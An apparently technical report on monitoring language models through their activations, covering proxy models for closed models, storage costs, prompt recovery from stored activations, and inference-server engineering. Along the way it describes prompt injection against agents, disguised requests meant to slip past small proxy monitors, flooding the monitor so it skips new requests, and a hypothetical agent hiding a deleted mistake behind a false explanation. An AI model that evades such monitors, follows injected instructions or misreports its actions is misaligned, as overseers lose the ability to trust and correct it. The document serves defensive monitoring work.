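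The researchers' tool, Sightline, runs a recorded call through a model and measures how much attention the output tokens pay to each input in each attention head. A model can attend to an input without using it, so a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, identifies which patterns of attention count as use. The researchers then treated each of the four models in turn as closed and ran its recorded calls through the other three.

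Accuracy is reported as Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to inputs the output used and inputs it ignored. A method that always answers "used" scores about 47 out of 100. The four models scored between 81 and 87 when reading their own calls. When one model read another's calls, its score ranged from 4.2 points below the other model's own score to 3.2 points above it, and averaged 0.4 points below across the 12 pairings. All three of the other models scored higher on Nemotron's calls than Nemotron did.

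This is good evidence that one model can stand in for another when the text contains the answer. Three frontier models had produced the labels by reading only the prompt and the output, so the task required no information from inside the model. The "closed" models were also small and had written reasoning switched off, whereas a frontier model may reason at length in text that the customer never receives.

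The result may not carry over to probes on the residual stream either. Xu and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' hidden states, and it scored only 70 to 72 even on a model's own calls.

They also tested Sightline on an agent under attack from injected instructions. A rule that blocked risky tool calls containing untrusted data stopped all 34 attack calls. But the agent's own model did the reading in that test. A company with a closed agent would need a proxy to do it, which the experiment didn't test.

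#### How much the original computation adds

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, studied the harder case of a monitor that has to judge something about the model itself, such as whether a hint changed its answer. They asked how much worse such a monitor performs if it sees the activations from the model rereading the exchange instead of those from the computation that produced the answer.

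In the first task, a model was given an online post and answered A or B on whether the writer was in the wrong. The prompt included the user's opinion, and the researchers also ran it without that opinion. A case counted as positive if the model agreed with the user's opinion but had answered differently without it. In the second task, an agent retrieved a proposed change to a program, along with an injected note telling it to accept the change. The monitor had to determine whether the agent would have rejected the change without the note.

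The monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the exchange had ended and used the internal state the model had built up to answer yes or no. The researchers trained one monitor on the original computation and three on altered versions of it. The first version paraphrased the input, the second put the whole exchange, word for word, into a single user message as a transcript, and the third kept the exchange intact but added an opening notice that it was a replay. Each monitor had to predict what the model had done in the original run.

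The table gives their results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| What the monitor used | Hint: Qwen3-14B | Hint: Qwen3-32B | Hint: Gemma 4 12B | Hint: Gemma 4 31B | Code: Qwen3-14B | Code: Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
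| Transcript in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Replay with a notice | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Answer probabilities only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

The original computation beat the best altered version every time, but by no more than 0.014. The advantage was larger in cases where, without the hint, rewording alone would have changed the model's answer. A security team may care more about these close calls than about the average case.

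The result is encouraging for proxies but incomplete. Every monitor in the experiment used the same model that had given the answer. A company might therefore expect a loss of about 0.01 from an ideal proxy, an exact copy of the closed model. A smaller model from another developer would probably lose more. The models also answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, which is very different from how a frontier agent works. The weak results for paraphrases suggest that a proxy should get the exact text that the closed model got, including the system prompt and the format of tool results.

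Some evidence does concern different models. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to predict behaviour and found that a model predicting its own behaviour had no consistent advantage over a model predicting another's. General ability mattered at least as much. The models answered questions in words, so the experiment didn't test probes, and the paper suggests that its tasks may not require access to a model's internals. Oldfield and colleagues also cite work by Ashuach and colleagues on probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. In that work, results from a model's own activations differed from results from another model's on questions that only one of the two models got right. A proxy is likely to be least reliable where it differs most from the closed model.

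#### What a proxy misses

A proxy can't show what the closed model worked out but didn't write. In the blackmail test, Anthropic's tool for describing Claude's activations found signs that Claude recognised it was being tested. A proxy reading the same transcript might also represent the scene as a test, but only because the scene looks staged to the proxy. If a closed agent decided in its hidden reasoning to delete the records of a mistake, then wrote that it was clearing out old files, the proxy would have only the written explanation to read.

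How much a company loses without access to the activations is uncertain. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can catch deception that never appears in a model's text, but it describes the results of earlier comparisons between probes and text-based monitors as mixed.

An attacker who suspects that the proxy is a small model can also look for disguised requests that only the closed model can decode. For example, a frontier model may solve the riddle about "winter's breath" and explain how to make hydrochloric acid, while an 8-billion-parameter proxy processes it only as a poem about the weather. The proxy's activations then contain no trace of the chemistry. A company can measure this weakness by collecting disguised requests that its closed model answers and checking how many the proxy scores as harmful. If the proxy misses many, a larger one may help, but it costs more and adds delay.

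Finally, a proxy can detect an instruction but can't show whether the closed model will follow it. Suppose 1,000 invoices contain hidden instructions and the closed model ignores 990 of them. A good proxy flags all 1,000 but can't identify the ten that will succeed. The company can block every flagged invoice, which is safe but may delay legitimate payments. Or it can let the agent continue and have the proxy also check the next tool call for an action that comes from the invoice rather than the user's task.

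### Asking the provider for scores

Scores from the closed model itself would avoid most of these blind spots. Customers of an API that returns log-probabilities can already compute a crude one, and Oldfield and colleagues tested it. When a model has to choose between two answers, the score is the difference between their log-probabilities:

margin = ln p(other answer) − ln p(chosen answer)

If the agent accepts a code change with probability 0.6 and rejects it with probability 0.4, the margin is about −0.4. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is about −4.6. When the margin is close to zero, a hint or an injected note could more easily have swayed the decision.

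This single number did well on the hint task, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96, but its AUROC fell by as much as 0.275 on the close calls. On the code task, it was hardly better than guessing for Qwen3-14B, at 0.56, but it slightly outperformed the trained monitor for Gemma 4 12B. A company can't rely on such a general score to detect a danger it hasn't tested the score on. The provider would have to run a probe trained for the behaviour in question.

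The customer can't train that probe without activations. It could send labelled examples to the provider, but these may contain confidential data and would reveal what the customer is worried about. Alternatively, it could train the probe on an open-weight model and have the provider apply it to the closed one. A standard probe wouldn't work on the closed model, because each model arranges its activations along different axes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) transferred standard probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and depth, and the probes did no better than chance.

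Their solution was to describe each text by its distance from a fixed set of reference texts, or anchors. Both models process the same few hundred anchors. For a new text x, entry i of its description is the angle between its activation and that of anchor aᵢ:

rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

Here g(x) joins the residual-stream vectors from all layers into one long vector. A question about picking locks might lie 30 degrees from an anchor about burglary and 80 degrees from one about baking. If another model produces similar angles, a probe trained on the angles can work on both models, even though their widths differ. The provider would need no labels and would have to run the anchors through its model only once.

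In a safety test, the probes predicted whether a text classifier would label a model's answer unsafe. On two sets of prompts, probes trained and used on the same model had AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.88. These fell to 0.86 and 0.84 when the probes were used on another model in the test group. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was outside the group, they fell to 0.58 and 0.67, although the 0.58 is unreliable because the newer models gave few unsafe answers to those prompts. A company couldn't know in advance whether its closed model would behave like the test group or like gpt-oss-20b, so the provider would have to test each probe on labelled cases.

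The method needs activations from both models, so it can't make a proxy's probe work on a closed model without the provider's help. But it could save work when a company replaces one proxy with another. Probes transfer more easily between closely related models. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), for example, found that probes for harmful behaviour worked well across different fine-tuned models.

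The customer has to trust even a good score, because they can't check how the provider calculated it. The customer could regularly send a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts and compare the scores with earlier ones. A sudden shift would show that the provider had changed the model or the probe.

### Relying on text monitors

If none of this is practical, text monitors remain an option. A proxy processes the same text as they do, so it is worth using only if it costs less to run or catches cases they miss. Oldfield and colleagues cite recent studies in which methods that used activations predicted model behaviour no more reliably than methods that used text alone.

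Cost is the clearest difference. Each of the frontier models that labelled the data for Xu and colleagues took about 13 seconds and cost about 4 cents per input, or $41,000 per million. A small model is a much cheaper judge but can be useless. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-8B with the same question, it answered yes for almost 99 percent of inputs and scored about 50. Sightline, using the same model's attention patterns, scored 86. The comparison favours Sightline because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the prompted model was given none. A company could also use those examples to train a small text classifier, which would be a fairer comparison.

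A company can decide whether to add a proxy to its text monitor by running both on the same labelled traffic, with thresholds that give each the same false positive rate. If the text monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful cases and the proxy catches only 80, the proxy may still be worth running, provided it catches most of the 10 that the text monitor missed.

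## How much data activations make, and what to keep

Even a company with full internal access has to decide which activations to store. Hurd's figure of 10 terabytes for one full context suggests that it can keep almost nothing. The residual stream is far smaller than that, and a simple formula gives its size:

bytes = tokens × layers kept × width × bytes per number

Most models compute activations in 16-bit precision, which takes two bytes per number.

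### Where ten terabytes comes from

Hurd's example was probably gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 24 layers, a width of 2,880 and a maximum context of 131,072 tokens for this model. Each token therefore produces 24 layers × 2,880 values × 2 bytes = 138,240 bytes of residual stream. The seven tokens of "How do I rob a bank?" produce about 1 megabyte, and a full context produces 18 gigabytes. Keeping only one layer reduces the full context to 0.75 gigabytes.

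Hurd put the first token at about 4 megabytes, 29 times as much. He probably counted every intermediate result inside each layer. Attention computes several more vectors for each token, and the feed-forward step runs four small networks, called experts, that the model selects for that token. A rough count gives 73,000 numbers per layer, or 3.5 megabytes across 24 layers. The final scores for the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary add 0.4 megabytes, which brings the total close to Hurd's figure. A monitor does not need most of these numbers, because each layer adds its results to the residual stream.

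Even at 4 megabytes per token, a full context comes to only about half a terabyte. The rest of the 10 terabytes must come from attention tables. At each position, attention assigns a weight to every earlier token, so the weights form a table with one row and one column per token. A layer has several attention heads, which do this calculation in parallel, and each head has its own table. Half of each table is empty, because a token can't attend to later ones:

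bytes = layers with full tables × heads × (tokens² ÷ 2) × bytes per number

In gpt-oss-20b, attention in every second layer covers only the last 128 tokens, which leaves 12 layers with full attention tables. Each of these layers has 64 heads, so a full context produces about 13 terabytes of tables, close to Hurd's estimate. Doubling the length of a prompt doubles the size of the residual stream but quadruples the size of these tables. *Glass-Box Security* gives this as a reason for Hurd's advice to read only the residual stream.

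In normal use, these tables never exist in full. OpenAI trained the model with Flash Attention, which computes each table one small block at a time in the GPU's fastest memory, uses each block to update a running total, and then discards it. Inference servers use similar code. An engineer who wanted to save the tables would have to replace this code with something slower. Even a monitor that relies on attention patterns, as Sightline does, needs only the rows for the output tokens and can add up the weights for each input.

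For the largest models, the residual stream alone can reach terabytes. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, a width of 7,168 and a context of 1,048,576 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. Its residual stream takes up 1.3 megabytes per token. A full context takes up 1.4 terabytes, or 15 gigabytes if only one layer is saved. Saving the attention tables would be impractical because, although only 24 layers use full attention, their tables would fill about 2.5 petabytes (2,500 terabytes) for one context.

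### From a research archive to a busy service

Goodfire saved the activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia, and the compressed files took up about 33 terabytes. The model has a width of 7,168, so the formula gives 43 terabytes before compression. Compression saved only about a quarter, probably because the last digits of each number are close to random. The text itself would take up 12 gigabytes at four bytes per token.

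Google DeepMind has built larger archives to train sparse autoencoders, networks that extract features from activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes storing activations for 8 billion tokens at four bytes per number, which took about 110 terabytes for each layer and type of activation in a model with 9 billion parameters. Storing every layer and type for two models took about 19 petabytes, and the whole archive was somewhat larger. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes for the successor, Gemma Scope 2.

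A commercial service would pass that total within days. Suppose it handles a trillion tokens a day, in 100 million conversations of 10,000 tokens each. This load is realistic, since OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models, handled 137 trillion tokens a week in early September, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). One layer of a model as wide as Kimi K3 would produce 14.3 petabytes of activations a day. Keeping the last 30 days would cost $8.6 million a month, at an assumed storage price of $20 per terabyte per month.

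Probe scores are far cheaper to keep than activations. Ten probes that each store a two-byte score for every token produce 20 terabytes a day, and keeping 30 days of scores costs $12,000 a month. If the service stores only each probe's highest score in a conversation, the daily volume falls to 2 gigabytes.

### What each choice gives up

The main reason to keep more than scores is that a team may later want to run a new detector over past traffic. Suppose that in June researchers publish a new way of disguising requests, and the team trains a probe to recognise it. Whether the team can then check if anyone used the method in May depends on what it stored. The table assumes the same trillion tokens a day and, where activations are kept, one layer with a width of 7,168.

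| What the service keeps | Volume per day | Can a new detector check past traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for every token, 16-bit | 14.3 petabytes | Yes, at that layer |
| Activations for every token, 8-bit | 7.2 petabytes | Yes, with some rounding error |
| Activations for a random 1 in 1,000 conversations | 14.3 terabytes | Only in the sample |
| One activation per conversation, from the last token | 1.4 terabytes | Yes, but it may miss brief signs |
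| Activations for 500 tokens around each alert, with alerts in 1 in 1,000 conversations | 0.7 terabytes | Only where an old detector raised an alert |
| Scores from ten probes for every token | 20 terabytes | No |
| Text | 4 terabytes | Yes, after recomputing the activations |

With saved scores, a team can check how many of last month's conversations a lower threshold would have flagged, or find the point at which an agent's score for data theft jumped. If it kept only the highest score from each conversation, it can still check the threshold but can't find the jump. It also can't use saved scores to try a new probe, because each score is one weighted sum of 7,168 numbers. It could calculate the new probe's scores from old ones only if the new weights were a combination of the old probes' weights, which is very unlikely with ten probes.

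Activations saved around alerts help with investigations, because a reviewer can run other probes on them. Engineers can also use the false alarms to retrain the detector. But the saved activations include none of the cases the detector missed, so they can't show the false negative rate, and a new probe trained only on them would tend to miss the same cases.

A random sample includes missed cases in their true proportion. It is also best for estimating how often a new detector would raise false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector would flag about 100 of the 100,000 conversations in a day's sample, enough for a reasonable estimate. The sample is much less useful for finding a rare attack. If attackers held 1,000 harmful conversations in May, the archive probably contains about one.

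Lower precision shrinks any of these archives. *Gemma Scope* found a negligible loss when its networks and the model ran at 16 bits instead of 32, but did not test 8 bits. A linear probe should tolerate some rounding, since many small errors cancel out when it sums 7,168 terms, but a team would have to check each probe. Even at 8 bits, a complete archive grows by 7 petabytes a day.

Keeping only one vector per conversation reduces storage much further. Attention carries information forward, so the vector at the last token may reflect everything before it. A new probe could score every past conversation from these stored vectors. It might still miss a hostile line in a long invoice if the model ignored the line and little trace of it remained in the last token's vector.

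#### Keeping the text and recomputing

The model can also recompute old activations from saved text. This costs less than the original run because the model can process the whole conversation in prefill. Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3 suggest how large the saving is. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

Recomputing activations costs about 48 cents per million tokens at the speed of Goodfire's eight-GPU machine and $3 per GPU per hour. A whole day's traffic would cost $476,000, so a team would normally narrow the search first. If a cheap text filter picked out 100,000 conversations that might contain the new disguise, recomputing their activations would cost about $480. The filter would have to be broad, because the team is looking for requests whose wording hides their meaning.

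Research projects have differed on whether to store activations or recompute them. *Gemma Scope* estimated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once. *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar project on Llama 3.1 8B, recomputed them as needed. It reported that activations take up 8 kilobytes per token, 4,096 times the 2 bytes needed for text, and found that loading so much data would slow training.

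Whether to store activations or recompute them depends heavily on prices and on how often the data is used. At the prices assumed here, activations for Goodfire's 3 billion tokens cost about $1,430 to recompute, and the 33 terabytes cost $660 a month to store, so storing them for up to about two months is cheaper than recomputing them once. Storage also suits researchers because they read the same activations repeatedly as they train one network after another. A security team may never look at most of its archive, so for ordinary traffic, keeping the text and recomputing activations for a small part of it when needed makes more sense.

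Recomputing activations works only if the team has kept everything the model processed, including the system prompt, tool results and any hidden reasoning. The team also needs the same weights, which means keeping a copy of each model it retires. The new activations will differ slightly from the originals, because the order in which GPUs add numbers changes with the other requests in the batch. The difference should matter little. In experiments by Oldfield and colleagues, even rerunning the model on an exchange with a notice added lowered a monitor's AUROC by only about 0.01.

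### How much text the activations reveal

Several research groups have shown that the content of conversations can be recovered from activations, so a company that has promised customers not to keep their conversations can't assume that it is safe to keep the activations instead.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same final vector. The distance between two prompts' vectors is a very smooth function of the model's weights, and such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them. The researchers ruled out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. The random initial weights have zero probability of falling in the thin set, and the researchers showed that ordinary training doesn't move them into it.

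The proof does not cover a model whose numbers have been rounded, but the experiments do. The researchers compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches in any model they tested. They also found none in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits.

#### Rebuilding a prompt token by token

The same paper describes a way to recover the prompt using the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. Since the activation at the first position depends only on the first token, an attacker can run candidate tokens through the model until one produces a matching vector. For the question about the bank, that token is "How". The attacker then keeps "How" fixed, tries candidates for the second token until "do" matches, and continues to the end of the prompt.

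Trying the whole vocabulary at every position would be slow, so the method uses gradients to choose promising candidates. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered every 10-token prompt in about nine minutes on average, after trying about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary. The method still works if each error in the activations is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates, so storing activations at lower precision doesn't reliably protect the prompts.

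In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a slower variant on the last layer of GPT-2 and recovered 97.5 percent of 10-token prompts exactly. Most errors involved common function words, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. An attacker would therefore be more likely to recover a name or a diagnosis than "the" or "of". An attacker can also check for errors by running the recovered tokens through the model, which should reproduce the stolen activations. A wrong token causes an obvious mismatch.

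#### Larger models and longer prompts

*What Does the Server See* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended these results beyond tiny models. Its attack adjusted all the positions of a guessed prompt at once until the activations matched those of the original. From fifth-layer activations, it recovered about 98 percent or more of the tokens for eight of ten models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, and between 92 and 96 percent for the two smallest Falcon models. The test prompts included patients' questions to doctors. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the attack took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer GPU.

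A monitor is more likely to read a middle layer than an early one, and prompts are harder to recover from deeper layers. Recovery is still possible, though. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B with an F1 score of about 87 out of 100. F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. None of their long prompts came back without errors, but someone reading this reconstruction would learn most of what the patient had written.

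Dong and colleagues also attacked a model without using its weights. They trained a second model to translate activations into text, using texts paired with their activations. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, it reached an F1 score of 81.6. The attacker must be able to get activations for their own texts, and needs examples that resemble the victim's. An outside company hired to monitor a model could easily meet both conditions, and Dong and colleagues name a dishonest safety auditor as one of the main threats.

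All these models are much smaller than Kimi K2, and most of the prompts were short. Recovering every conversation from a large archive would take a lot of computing. But a thief would probably care about only a few customers, and could attack just their records.

#### Whether noise or gaps would help

Fan and colleagues tested defences that could be applied to activations before storing them. Adding moderate noise hardly hindered their attack, and neither did setting the smaller half of the numbers to zero. On their smallest model, much stronger noise cut the share of tokens the attack recovered correctly to about 4 percent, but it also ruined the model's answers.

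That last objection applies less to an archive. Fan and colleagues studied a system that feeds the noisy activations back into the model to produce the answer. Stored activations aren't fed back, so a team can add as much noise as its probes can tolerate. But the archive is meant for future probes, and the team can't know how much noise those will tolerate.

Keeping fewer positions also makes prompts harder to recover. The token-by-token method needs an unbroken sequence from the start of the prompt, which an archive of last-token vectors or fragments around alerts doesn't provide. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the last vector alone still identifies the whole prompt, but they left the problem of recovering the prompt efficiently from that vector to future work. That problem could be solved while the archive still exists, so it would be unwise to rely on this protection.

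A handful of probe scores can be sensitive even though they can't be turned back into a conversation. A high score for self-harm next to a customer's name, for example, is information about that person's health.

#### Protecting the archive

Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue that they should be subject to the same data-protection duties as prompts. They contrast their position with a 2024 argument by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data. The commissioner's argument was about traces of training data in the weights, whereas activations encode what a particular user has just typed.

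A company should encrypt stored activations, restrict access to them and delete them on the same schedule as conversations. When a customer asks it to delete a conversation, it also has to find and delete the matching activations, including any in random samples or training sets. Each stored activation therefore needs a label that identifies its conversation. If a contract forbids keeping the text, the company should assume that it forbids keeping the activations too.

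Storing activations is riskier for a company running an open-weight model, because anyone who steals them can download the weights needed to decode them. Sending activations to an outside security vendor amounts to sending the conversations. The company can avoid this by running the vendor's probes on its own machines and sharing only the scores.

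## Reading activations without slowing the service

A researcher working in a notebook can read activations with a few lines of code. PyTorch, the library behind most open models, supports hooks, which are Python functions that run whenever part of the model finishes and receive that part's output. With one prompt on one GPU, the output is a table with a row for each token. The hook saves a copy, and it hardly matters if this slows the model down.

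Reading activations with hooks can substantially slow an inference server, the software that runs a model for many users at once. Servers such as vLLM and SGLang get much of their speed from optimisations that interfere with hooks. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, found that PyTorch hooks at seven points in every layer added 34 to 60 percent overhead to batch jobs. Their own tool, designed around these optimisations, added 0.4 to 6.8 percent.

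### What each optimisation breaks

With continuous batching, the server combines waiting work from different users into one table at every pass through the network, with one row per token. Suppose Ana's and Carl's answers are under way when Ben sends a seven-token prompt. The next pass has nine rows: one for Ana, seven for Ben and one for Carl. The pass after that has three rows, because Ben's answer has begun. When Ana's answer ends, Ben's and Carl's rows each move up by one. Nothing in the table identifies the users, so a monitor needs the server's scheduling record for every pass to match rows to users, and a mistake in matching them could block Carl for something Ben wrote.

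The server also splits long prompts into pieces, a technique called chunked prefill, so that one user's long document doesn't delay responses to everyone else. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per piece, a 20,000-token document takes three passes. A monitor that treats the last pass as the whole prompt would check only the final 3,616 tokens and could miss hostile text earlier in the document.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer across several GPUs, which then add up their results. With two GPUs, if one computes 2 for an entry of the activation vector and the other computes 3, the correct value is 5. A hook that runs before the addition gets only a partial sum on each GPU, while one that runs afterwards gets the same complete vector on all of them.

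Other ways of dividing a model put different layers on different machines. For Kimi K3, LMSYS recommends splitting the 93 layers into eight stages for prefill, with about 12 layers on each GPU. It recommends separate machines with a different arrangement for decode. A probe that reads layers 20 and 60 would then need data from two GPUs, and any score it had built up during prefill would have to move to another machine with the request.

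Ordinary hooks are slow mainly because of recorded GPU graphs. One pass consists of a long series of small GPU programs, called kernels, and the CPU needs time to start each one. With NVIDIA's CUDA graphs, a server records the series once and then replays it with far less work for the CPU. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) reports that in a test of prefill on gpt-oss-120b, a full recording ran 1.93 times as fast as starting the kernels individually. But a replay repeats the same operations at the same memory addresses and doesn't run ordinary Python, so a hook with a condition, such as "if the score is above 0.9, save this vector", has no effect during a replay.

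An engineer can either interrupt the recording or make the monitor part of it. SGLang's default method for prefill now allows interruptions. The server replays one segment, runs a marked function normally, and then replays the next segment. In the same test, this was 1.70 times as fast as starting the kernels individually, so most of the gain remains. Each extra interruption would add some time.

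In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) took the other approach and recorded the monitors together with the model. They replaced the condition with a table of bits, one for each combination of request and monitor. The server updates this table before every pass, and each monitor processes only the rows whose bits are set, so the recording never changes. An operator can also switch off a monitor between passes in microseconds. With ordinary vLLM, removing a monitor from the recording requires restarting the service, which took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and a minute for larger ones.

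With prompt caching, the model doesn't compute some activations for a new request. Attention produces vectors called keys and values for every token, and later tokens use them. The server stores these vectors, and when a new request starts with the same text as an earlier one, it loads them and skips the computation for that text. If an agent sends a cached 10,000-token history followed by a 200-token tool result, the model computes activations only for roughly the last 200 tokens, or 2 percent of the text.

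Reusing the cached history does no harm if the monitor scored it the first time and the server kept the result. But a team that switches on a new detector at noon could miss an instruction hidden in a document that the server cached that morning. The server could recompute the cached text, but it would lose the computation saved by caching. Or the team could use a probe that reads only the last token of the prompt, which the model has to process anyway to start its answer. Such a probe may miss a brief sign early in a long document.

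Speculative decoding causes the opposite problem, because the model computes activations for text that never appears. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and discards the wrong ones. In LMSYS's setup for Kimi K3, the large model checks eight positions at a time and, on chat traffic, typically rejects five. If a monitor scored all eight, most of its computation would be on text that no user receives, and it could stop an answer because of a rejected guess. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids this by running after the check and reading only accepted tokens. The monitor also reduces computation by reusing keys and values that the drafting component has already computed.

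### How Goodfire saved activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire had to solve several of these problems to build its archive of 3 billion tokens. It gives 100 tokens a second as a speed for a naive approach, and at that rate the job would have taken almost a year. Its engineers modified SGLang to copy activations out while the model ran.

The engineers chose to read the residual stream just after a layer had added its feed-forward output. By then the GPUs had combined the partial results that tensor parallelism produces, so the engineers didn't need to assemble the vector from fragments.

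The server copies the vectors to a staging buffer, a reserved block of the GPU's own memory, and carries on with the next layer. Sending them straight to the CPU would have made the GPU wait. The server also adds a short record to a queue in CPU memory. The record contains the copy's location, the tokens it belongs to, and a marker that shows when the copy is complete.

A separate CPU thread processes this queue. It waits for each marker and then transfers the vectors to pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can send data there directly. The model keeps computing during the transfer.

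Finally, a writer thread restores the order that the optimisations removed. It splits each batch at the boundaries between requests and labels every piece with its request and position. For a prompt that arrived in chunks, it adds each chunk's starting position to the token positions within it, so token 100 of the second chunk in the earlier example becomes token 8,292 of the document. It then compresses the data and writes it to disk. This bookkeeping is easy to get wrong, partly because some of SGLang's fields mean different things in prefill and decode.

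At 14,000 tokens a second per machine, ten machines needed 3 billion ÷ 140,000 = 21,400 seconds, or about six hours. The bandwidth for each machine follows from the model's width:

14,000 tokens per second × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes = 201 megabytes per second

After compression, the writer had to store about 154 megabytes per second. The connection between a recent GPU and its CPU can carry around 60 gigabytes per second, so one layer uses less than half a percent of it. Saving all 61 layers would produce 12 gigabytes per second. The connections could still carry that, but few disks could write it fast enough. For a single layer, the engineering effort therefore goes into keeping the GPU from waiting and the records in order.

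The pipeline handled only prefill, which is a serious gap in a template for live monitoring. Goodfire already had the complete texts and only needed the model to reread them, so it could do without recorded graphs. These graphs matter most in decode, when the model does little work per pass and starting kernels takes a larger share of the time.

A live monitor also has to follow the answer as the model writes it. LMSYS measured about 113 tokens a second for a single user of Kimi K3 without speculative decoding, or about 9 milliseconds per token. If a monitor made the GPU wait one millisecond at every token, the answer would take 11 percent longer, but users wouldn't notice the same wait once per prompt.

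### Sending out vectors or scores

Yu and colleagues extended the staging approach to decode. Their tool puts the copying step inside the recorded graph, so the GPU copies each vector to a buffer without involving the CPU, and a separate thread empties the buffer. With vLLM under moderate load, exporting the residual stream from every layer added about 6 percent to response times on average. In a separate test of a single decode step, the overhead was 5 percent with this design. Without the GPU-side buffer it was 64 percent, because the fallback used Python hooks and lost the benefit of recorded graphs.

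A buffer can absorb a short burst of data, but it fills up if data keeps arriving faster than the tool can record it. In a prefill test that captured 325 points, including full attention tables, the overhead rose to between 575 and 726 percent. An operator can then either let the model slow down or stop observing some requests. One of the tool's built-in policies stops observing the most recent requests first, so that the tool can finish recording the older ones.

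That policy is reasonable for research, but an attacker could exploit it by sending a flood of long prompts to overload the export, then submitting the harmful request while the monitor is skipping new requests. A second policy prioritises requests that match a pattern, but this helps only if the team can recognise suspicious requests before the monitor scores them.

Running the probe on the GPU largely removes the problem, because only the scores have to leave the GPU. The table uses the speed of Goodfire's machine.

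| What leaves the GPUs | Data per second |
|---|---|
| Activations from all 61 layers | 12 gigabytes |
| Activations from one layer | 201 megabytes |
| Scores from ten probes for every token | 280 kilobytes |
| Highest score from each of ten probes per 10,000-token conversation | 28 bytes |

Blum and colleagues built nine published methods for monitoring or steering a model into vLLM and measured how much each slowed a fully loaded server, using up to four models per method. Throughput fell by 1.84 percent on average, and a probe on a single layer was among the methods that reduced it least. The scores stay on the GPU until the end of the pass, when the server has to coordinate with the CPU anyway and copies out a few bytes per request. Running six methods together reduced throughput by 9.7 percent.

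Sparse autoencoders need much more computation and memory than probes, because they multiply each vector by a very large table of weights. One autoencoder lengthened the time between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1 percent, depending on the model, and five lengthened it by 13.5 to 42.8 percent. In another test, five of them took up 11.5 gigabytes on each GPU, which left less memory for users' conversations. A monitor doesn't always need every feature, and *GateWatch* (2026) describes a system that computes only the ones its detectors use. It computes each feature once, however many detectors share it.

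These results are encouraging, but OrigaMI is a prototype. It doesn't yet isolate each monitor's memory, so a faulty monitor could corrupt another's scores. It also can't apply different monitors to requests that share a cached prompt. A service that scores all its traffic on the GPU can still export vectors for a small random sample to test new probes.

### Updating a score with every token

A probe scores each token, but the decision concerns the whole prompt or answer. Most probes can update a combined score at each new token, so the server doesn't need to keep all the earlier activations and recalculate from the start. It keeps only a running total and a count for an average, or the highest score so far for a maximum. *GateWatch* uses similarly simple rules that check whether a feature is active at the latest token, has been active at any point, or has been active at least twice.

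Attention probes look harder to update. They give each token a value v, which counts for or against the harmful label, and an importance s, and they average the values with weights of eˢ. Every new token changes the share that all the earlier ones receive. Kramár and colleagues show in Appendix L of their paper on Gemini that the server can still update the result from two stored numbers, the current average A and the total weight Z:

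new Z = Z + eˢ

new A = A + (eˢ ÷ new Z) × (v − A)

Suppose the first two tokens each have a weight of 1 and a value of 0, so A is 0 and Z is 2. The third token belongs to a hostile instruction and has a weight of 8 and a value of 5. Z becomes 10, and A becomes 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4. A fourth token with a weight of 2 and a value of 0 raises Z to 12 and lowers A to 3.3. Calculating the weighted average of all four tokens from scratch gives the same answer, 40 ÷ 12. In practice, the server stores the logarithm of Z, because eˢ can grow too large for the number format.

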